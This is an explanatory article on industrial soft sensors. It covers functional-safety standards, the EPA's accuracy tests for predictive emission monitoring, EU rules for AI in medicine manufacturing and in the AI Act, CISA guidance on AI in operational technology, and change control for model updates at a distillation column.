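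A controller and a safety system that share an instrument do not fail independently. If the controller fails on 10% of demands and the safety system on 1%, independent failures would coincide on 0.1%. But suppose both use the same pressure transmitter, which causes half of the safety system's failures. The transmitter then disables both layers on 0.5% of demands, and other combinations of faults bring the total to 0.55%, more than five times the rate for independent failures. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends preventing such common failures by using different technologies, such as relief valves, and independent utilities.

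A soft sensor can guide the controller, raise an alarm or inform the operator. The butane estimate has no safety function, because off-specification product is a commercial problem. Other estimates do concern safety. For example, unreacted material in a polymer reactor could suddenly react and overheat the vessel, and an alarm on the estimated amount might give an early warning.

Plants often copy the readings of safety transmitters to the control system, where a soft sensor can use them. If data flows only from the safety system to the control system, the safety system still works when the soft sensor fails. But the plant cannot count the soft sensor's alarm as an additional independent layer of protection, because one faulty transmitter can disable both the alarm and the safety system. For the same reason, a value estimated from two safety transmitters cannot replace the reading of a failed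 third one.

### What the safety standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both cover a safety system from the first hazard analysis through design, testing and operation to later modifications. Engineers use the hazard analysis to assign each safety function a safety integrity level. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 means it fails on 1% to 10% of demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4.

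The basic control system falls below this scale. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from the control system. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* reports that a plant may claim two layers within the control system if that system did not start the dangerous event, but only one if it did. For the cooling failure, the plant may count both the controller and the alarm, provided they are independent enough. If a wrong estimate had made the controller overheat the column, only the alarm would count, and the calculated accident rate would be ten times higher if the event started equally often.

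Kenexis also warns that a standby controller does not count as redundancy. The same applies to soft sensors, because a second copy of the network receives the same readings and produces the same error.

Inspectors use these standards, although they are not laws. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls IEC 61511 a convenient framework for assessing sites that have followed no particular standard. The IEC 61511 collection IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of the standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

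IEC 61508 is closer to being revised. Its second edition dates from 2010, and voting on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* listed the new edition as expected in early 2027.

To address AI, the new edition sorts software into technology classes. Engineers can develop class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. BSI's draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies directly to class I, but applies to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A formula with three or four inputs would be an easy candidate for class I because an engineer can check it term by term, while a network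 with 10,101 weights probably would not be.

That specification is still in progress. It follows iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the part with the requirements as a project. The comment period for a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

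The specification covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI. The last arrangement is the practical one for soft sensors today. For example, the network may help run the column, while a pressure switch that does not use the network's estimate cuts off the steam.

### An estimate in place of a measurement

In the United States, a plant can show that it complies with an air-pollution limit by estimating its emissions instead of measuring them with the usual gas analyser in the chimney. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) estimates a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides from fuel flow, temperatures and other readings. Dow's turbine soft sensors, which passed their audits for ten years, were PEMS.

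The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the tests in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The specification allows physics-based models and linear or nonlinear regression models, which would include neural networks. For regression models, the owner has to make the training data available.

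Before the first test, the owner defines an operating envelope, the lowest and highest permitted value of each input. Estimates made outside the envelope are not valid evidence of compliance. A system normally needs at least three inputs, and the plant may burn only fuels that the training or the tests have covered. Training must end before certification begins, so the accuracy test always uses new data.

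Testers then compare the estimates with a reference method at low, medium and high load. A system that only reports excess emissions needs at least three runs at each load, or nine in total. One that demonstrates continual compliance needs nine at each load, or 27. With a continuous reference instrument, each run takes at least 21 minutes. The main score is the relative accuracy:

$$RA=\frac{|\bar d|+|cc|}{\overline{RM}}\times100\%, \qquad cc=t_{0.025}\,\frac{S_d}{\sqrt n}$$

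Here *d̄* is the average difference between the reference measurements and the estimates, *S*_d is the standard deviation of the differences, *n* is the number of runs, and the denominator is the average reference measurement. The term *cc* adds a margin for chance. For nine runs, *t* is 2.306. A lower score is better, and the limits depend on the concentration in parts per million (ppm):

| Concentration | Certification and yearly test | Quarterly audit |
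|---|---|---|
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10% or less | Average within 10% of the reference |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20% or less | Average within 20%, and within 2 ppm if the level is 20 ppm or less |
| Below 10 ppm | Average difference of 2 ppm or less | Average within 2 ppm |

Suppose the legal limit is 90 ppm. In nine runs at medium load, the reference averages 50 ppm, the estimates are 3 ppm too low on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 ppm. Then *cc* is 3.07 ppm and the relative accuracy is (3 + 3.07)/50, or 12.1%, so the system passes. When emissions are below half the legal limit, testers divide by the limit instead of the reference average, so a limit of 120 ppm would give a relative accuracy of 5.1%.

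A system for continual compliance must pass three more tests. The first checks for bias at medium load. If the average difference (reference minus estimate) exceeds *cc*, the owner must multiply future estimates by a correction factor. The rule therefore corrects only estimates that are too low, which are the ones that could hide pollution. In the example, the average difference of 3 ppm is less than the *cc* of 3.07 ppm, so the estimates stay 3 ppm too low. The second test compares the scatter of the estimates with that of the measurements. The third requires a correlation of at least 0.8 across all three loads.

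The correlation test is easier than it looks. Suppose emissions average 20, 50 and 80 ppm at the three loads and vary around each average with a standard deviation of 5 ppm. Take a model that gets the three averages right but whose other variation, also 5 ppm, is unrelated to the true emissions. Its correlation is

$$r=\frac{600}{600+25}=0.96$$

where 600 is the variance between the loads and 25 is the variance within each. With a 90 ppm limit, this model would usually pass the other tests too, although it knows nothing except the load. That may be good enough for an emissions report. The column's operator, who needs to see a rise from 1.8 to 2.1% butane at constant production, would get no help from such a model.

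After certification, the plant must check every input for faults at least once a day. It can use duplicate instruments, a spot check at known conditions or a model that compares the inputs. If the software replaces a failed reading with a reconstructed one, the owner needs approval before using the result.

The accuracy tests also continue. Each year the plant carries out a nine-run test at normal load, and in each of the other three quarters it makes three half-hour comparisons, often with a portable analyser, for a total of 18 comparisons a year. After a year without failures, including the next yearly test, one mid-year audit of three comparisons can replace the quarterly audits, reducing the total to 12 a year. By contrast, the column's laboratory produces 1,095 results a year.

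With so few comparisons, sizeable errors can persist. If the true level is 50 ppm and the estimates have drifted 8 ppm too low, with the same scatter as before, the system would pass about 80% of the quarterly audits, which use only the average difference. It would fail about 75% of the yearly tests, which add the margin for chance to that difference.

A plant must certify the system again from the start after a failed audit or any change that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing or new pollution controls. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first. A plant certified at 80 to 100% of its range must also pass new tests before relying on estimates at 50%. If it replaces an important sensor with one that has a different output or scaling, it must run another test of the kind required each year.

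These rules address several faults that research papers often leave unaddressed: testing on training data, reporting one score for all conditions and trusting estimates outside the training range. They do not require the system to outperform a simple baseline. They also do not transfer easily to every soft sensor, because a portable analyser can measure a chimney gas on the spot, but many quality variables still need laboratory analysis.

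### Medicines and models that keep learning

Medicine makers use soft sensors under the name process analytical technology, which the US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged since 2004. The aim is to measure quality during production instead of testing only the finished batch. For example, an instrument might shine near-infrared light on a powder while a model estimates the moisture or drug content from the light absorbed. If regulators accept the estimate, the manufacturer may be able to release the batch without the usual laboratory test. An error in the estimate could then reach patients, because there would be no laboratory result to check it against.

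In July 2025, European regulators published a draft Annex 22 on AI for their guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers critical uses that affect patients, product quality or data. The draft accepts models that are both static (their weights do not change in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft would exclude adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, from critical uses.

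A network with frozen weights meets both conditions, but a recursive model that refits itself after every laboratory result does not. A bias update is harder to classify because the weights stay fixed, yet the same readings give a different estimate after the next result. If the rules treated bias updates as learning, manufacturers would have to approve each correction by hand or give up the most common protection against drift.

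Engineers can still retrain a static model, but each new version becomes a controlled change. Scilife, a software supplier, gives the example of a camera system that has inspected vials reliably for a year. A routine update then replaces the model with a version the manufacturer has not validated. Scilife notes that existing rules for computer systems already treat this as a controlled change. At the Merck chemical plant, coverage recovered when researchers retrained the model roughly every ten days. A medicine maker that retrained as often would have to manage about 36 controlled changes a year.

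The restrictions may still change. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many consultation respondents opposed banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and began to reconsider its position. On 19 October 2026, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a consultation draft. Inspectors are also preparing, and according to Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*, the committee of PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, supported setting up an expert group on AI in early November.

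### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, event logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property.

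Most soft sensors fall outside that category. The butane estimate has no safety function, and refining and chemical production are not on the list. Drinking water is on the list, but a network that helps to schedule membrane cleaning at a treatment plant would normally still be outside the category, while one that decides when to shut off unsafe water would probably be inside it.

A second category covers safety components of products such as pressure equipment, if EU law requires an independent body to assess the product. A soft sensor that is part of a boiler's protection could fall into this category.

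Neither set of duties applies yet. An amendment postponed the duties for listed uses, such as water supply, to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary, but it covers soft sensors more directly than the AI Act does, because it deals with machine-learning models at every level of a plant.

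The agencies first advise owners to ask whether an established technology would do the job. For a soft sensor, this means comparing the neural network with a linear model before accepting the network's extra upkeep. They also advise owners to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, record inputs and outputs with timestamps, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They recommend that operators practise checking AI outputs against other instruments and running the plant without AI. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

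The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. This advice is hard to apply literally, because plants have used neural estimates in automatic control since the 1990s and nobody could approve a correction every minute. As a workable alternative for active systems, the agencies allow owners to define thresholds or other readings that bring in a person. The column's controller could make small corrections by itself and call the operator for large ones.

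For network security, the agencies prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network. This works for an estimate shown on an office dashboard. But automatic control requires sending the estimate back into the control network, so a soft sensor used this way should run inside the plant's own network.

The agencies also recommend updating models continuously with new data, while the draft medicines annex would keep self-adapting models out of critical uses. These positions conflict if the model updates itself, but not if engineers update it and test each version.

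### Change control in the plant

Change control means that someone assesses, tests and approves a change before it takes effect. Under US safety rules, plants with highly hazardous chemicals already need written procedures for changes to their technology and equipment. A new set of weights deserves similar treatment if a controller uses the estimate, although no pipe or valve has changed. For the column, the plant might set these rules:

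| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| Automatic bias update, total bias up to 0.2 points | The system records it |
| Total bias above 0.2 points | An engineer looks for the cause |
| New thermometer | Comparison with the neighbouring trays and one extra sample |
| Refit with the same inputs | Test on later results, check of the response to reflux and temperature, three days of silent running |
| New inputs or a new type of network | Rolling test and a full silent trial |

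Each version of the model needs a number and a record of its training dates, inputs, test scores and approver. The archive should store the version number with every estimate, so that engineers can later tell whether a change in the error came from the process or from the software. The plant should keep the previous version ready to run. CISA recommends that logs distinguish actions by AI from actions by people, and engineers also need that distinction when they train the next model.

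A limit on the controller's movements reduces the damage from a wrong estimate. Suppose the controller may change the heating by no more than the equivalent of 1 °C on the tray unless the operator approves. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, the controller lowers the true temperature from 95 to 94 °C, and the butane content rises from 1.8 to 1.9%. Without the limit, it would have risen to 2.1%. The limit also makes the fault visible on the screen, because the estimate stays at 1.6%, below its target, and the controller stays at its limit, whereas without it the fault would have looked like a short disturbance.

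The limit also stops the controller when a real change needs more heat. Limiting how fast the controller can change the temperature is less restrictive, but the permitted rate has to be low to protect the product. A laboratory result can take 10 hours to reveal a shift, and 2 °C of cooling is enough to raise the butane content from 1.8% to the 2.0% maximum. The controller could therefore change the temperature by only 0.2 °C an hour, which is too slow to correct most disturbances, so a fixed range around the operator's setting is more useful.

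Limits do not help if nobody checks the estimate, so the plant also needs a written minimum number of laboratory samples that staff cannot cut to save money. For the column, this could be, for example, one a day in steady operation, plus the extra samples after feed changes and repairs. If a scheduled result is missing, the system could widen the displayed interval and, if a second is missing, return control of the heating to the operator.

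Someone has to be responsible for each of these tasks. A process engineer might look after the model, an instrument technician its inputs and the laboratory manager the laboratory results, while the operator on shift has authority to switch the estimate off. CISA recommends assigning duties to suppliers too, with contracts that require them to explain the AI features of their products and let the plant disable those features.

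### Checks or late results

All these checks take time, and a plant without its soft sensor has to rely on late laboratory results. If the butane content passes the limit at a random moment, the next sample comes 4 hours later on average, and its result 2 hours after that. The column makes 480 tonnes of off-specification product in those 6 hours. With an accurate estimate, the operator might respond within half an hour, after 40 tonnes. If this happens twice a month, the column would make 880 tonnes more off-specification product a month without the soft sensor.

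A wrong estimate can cost as much in one day. The faulty thermometer in the earlier example led the controller to make roughly 760 to 1,400 tonnes above the limit. Suppose a bad refit would cause a similar loss, and that three days of silent running would catch it. Switching the soft sensor off for those three days costs about 88 tonnes on average. The check then pays if the chance *p* of a bad refit satisfies

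$$p>\frac{88}{1{,}080}\approx 8\%$$

where 1,080 tonnes is the middle of the range. The plant can usually avoid most of the 88 tonnes by leaving the old version in service while the new one runs silently. The check is then worthwhile even if bad refits are rare. The exception is an old version that has already failed, for example after a catalyst change, when a long approval keeps operators on late results just as the process is least familiar.

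Heavy procedures can also do harm by discouraging updates. If each refit needs weeks of paperwork, engineers may leave a drifting model in place or use an unapproved spreadsheet. A plant can limit this by matching the checks to how the estimate is used. An estimate that only appears on a screen needs a visible warning when its inputs fail and regular comparison with laboratory results. Automatic control justifies the movement limits and the silent run, and an estimate that replaces a legal measurement or a medicine's release test justifies formal certification.

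This trade-off does not apply to the safety instrumented system. The pressure transmitter that triggers the system responds within seconds, so late butane results are no reason to connect the estimate to the system.
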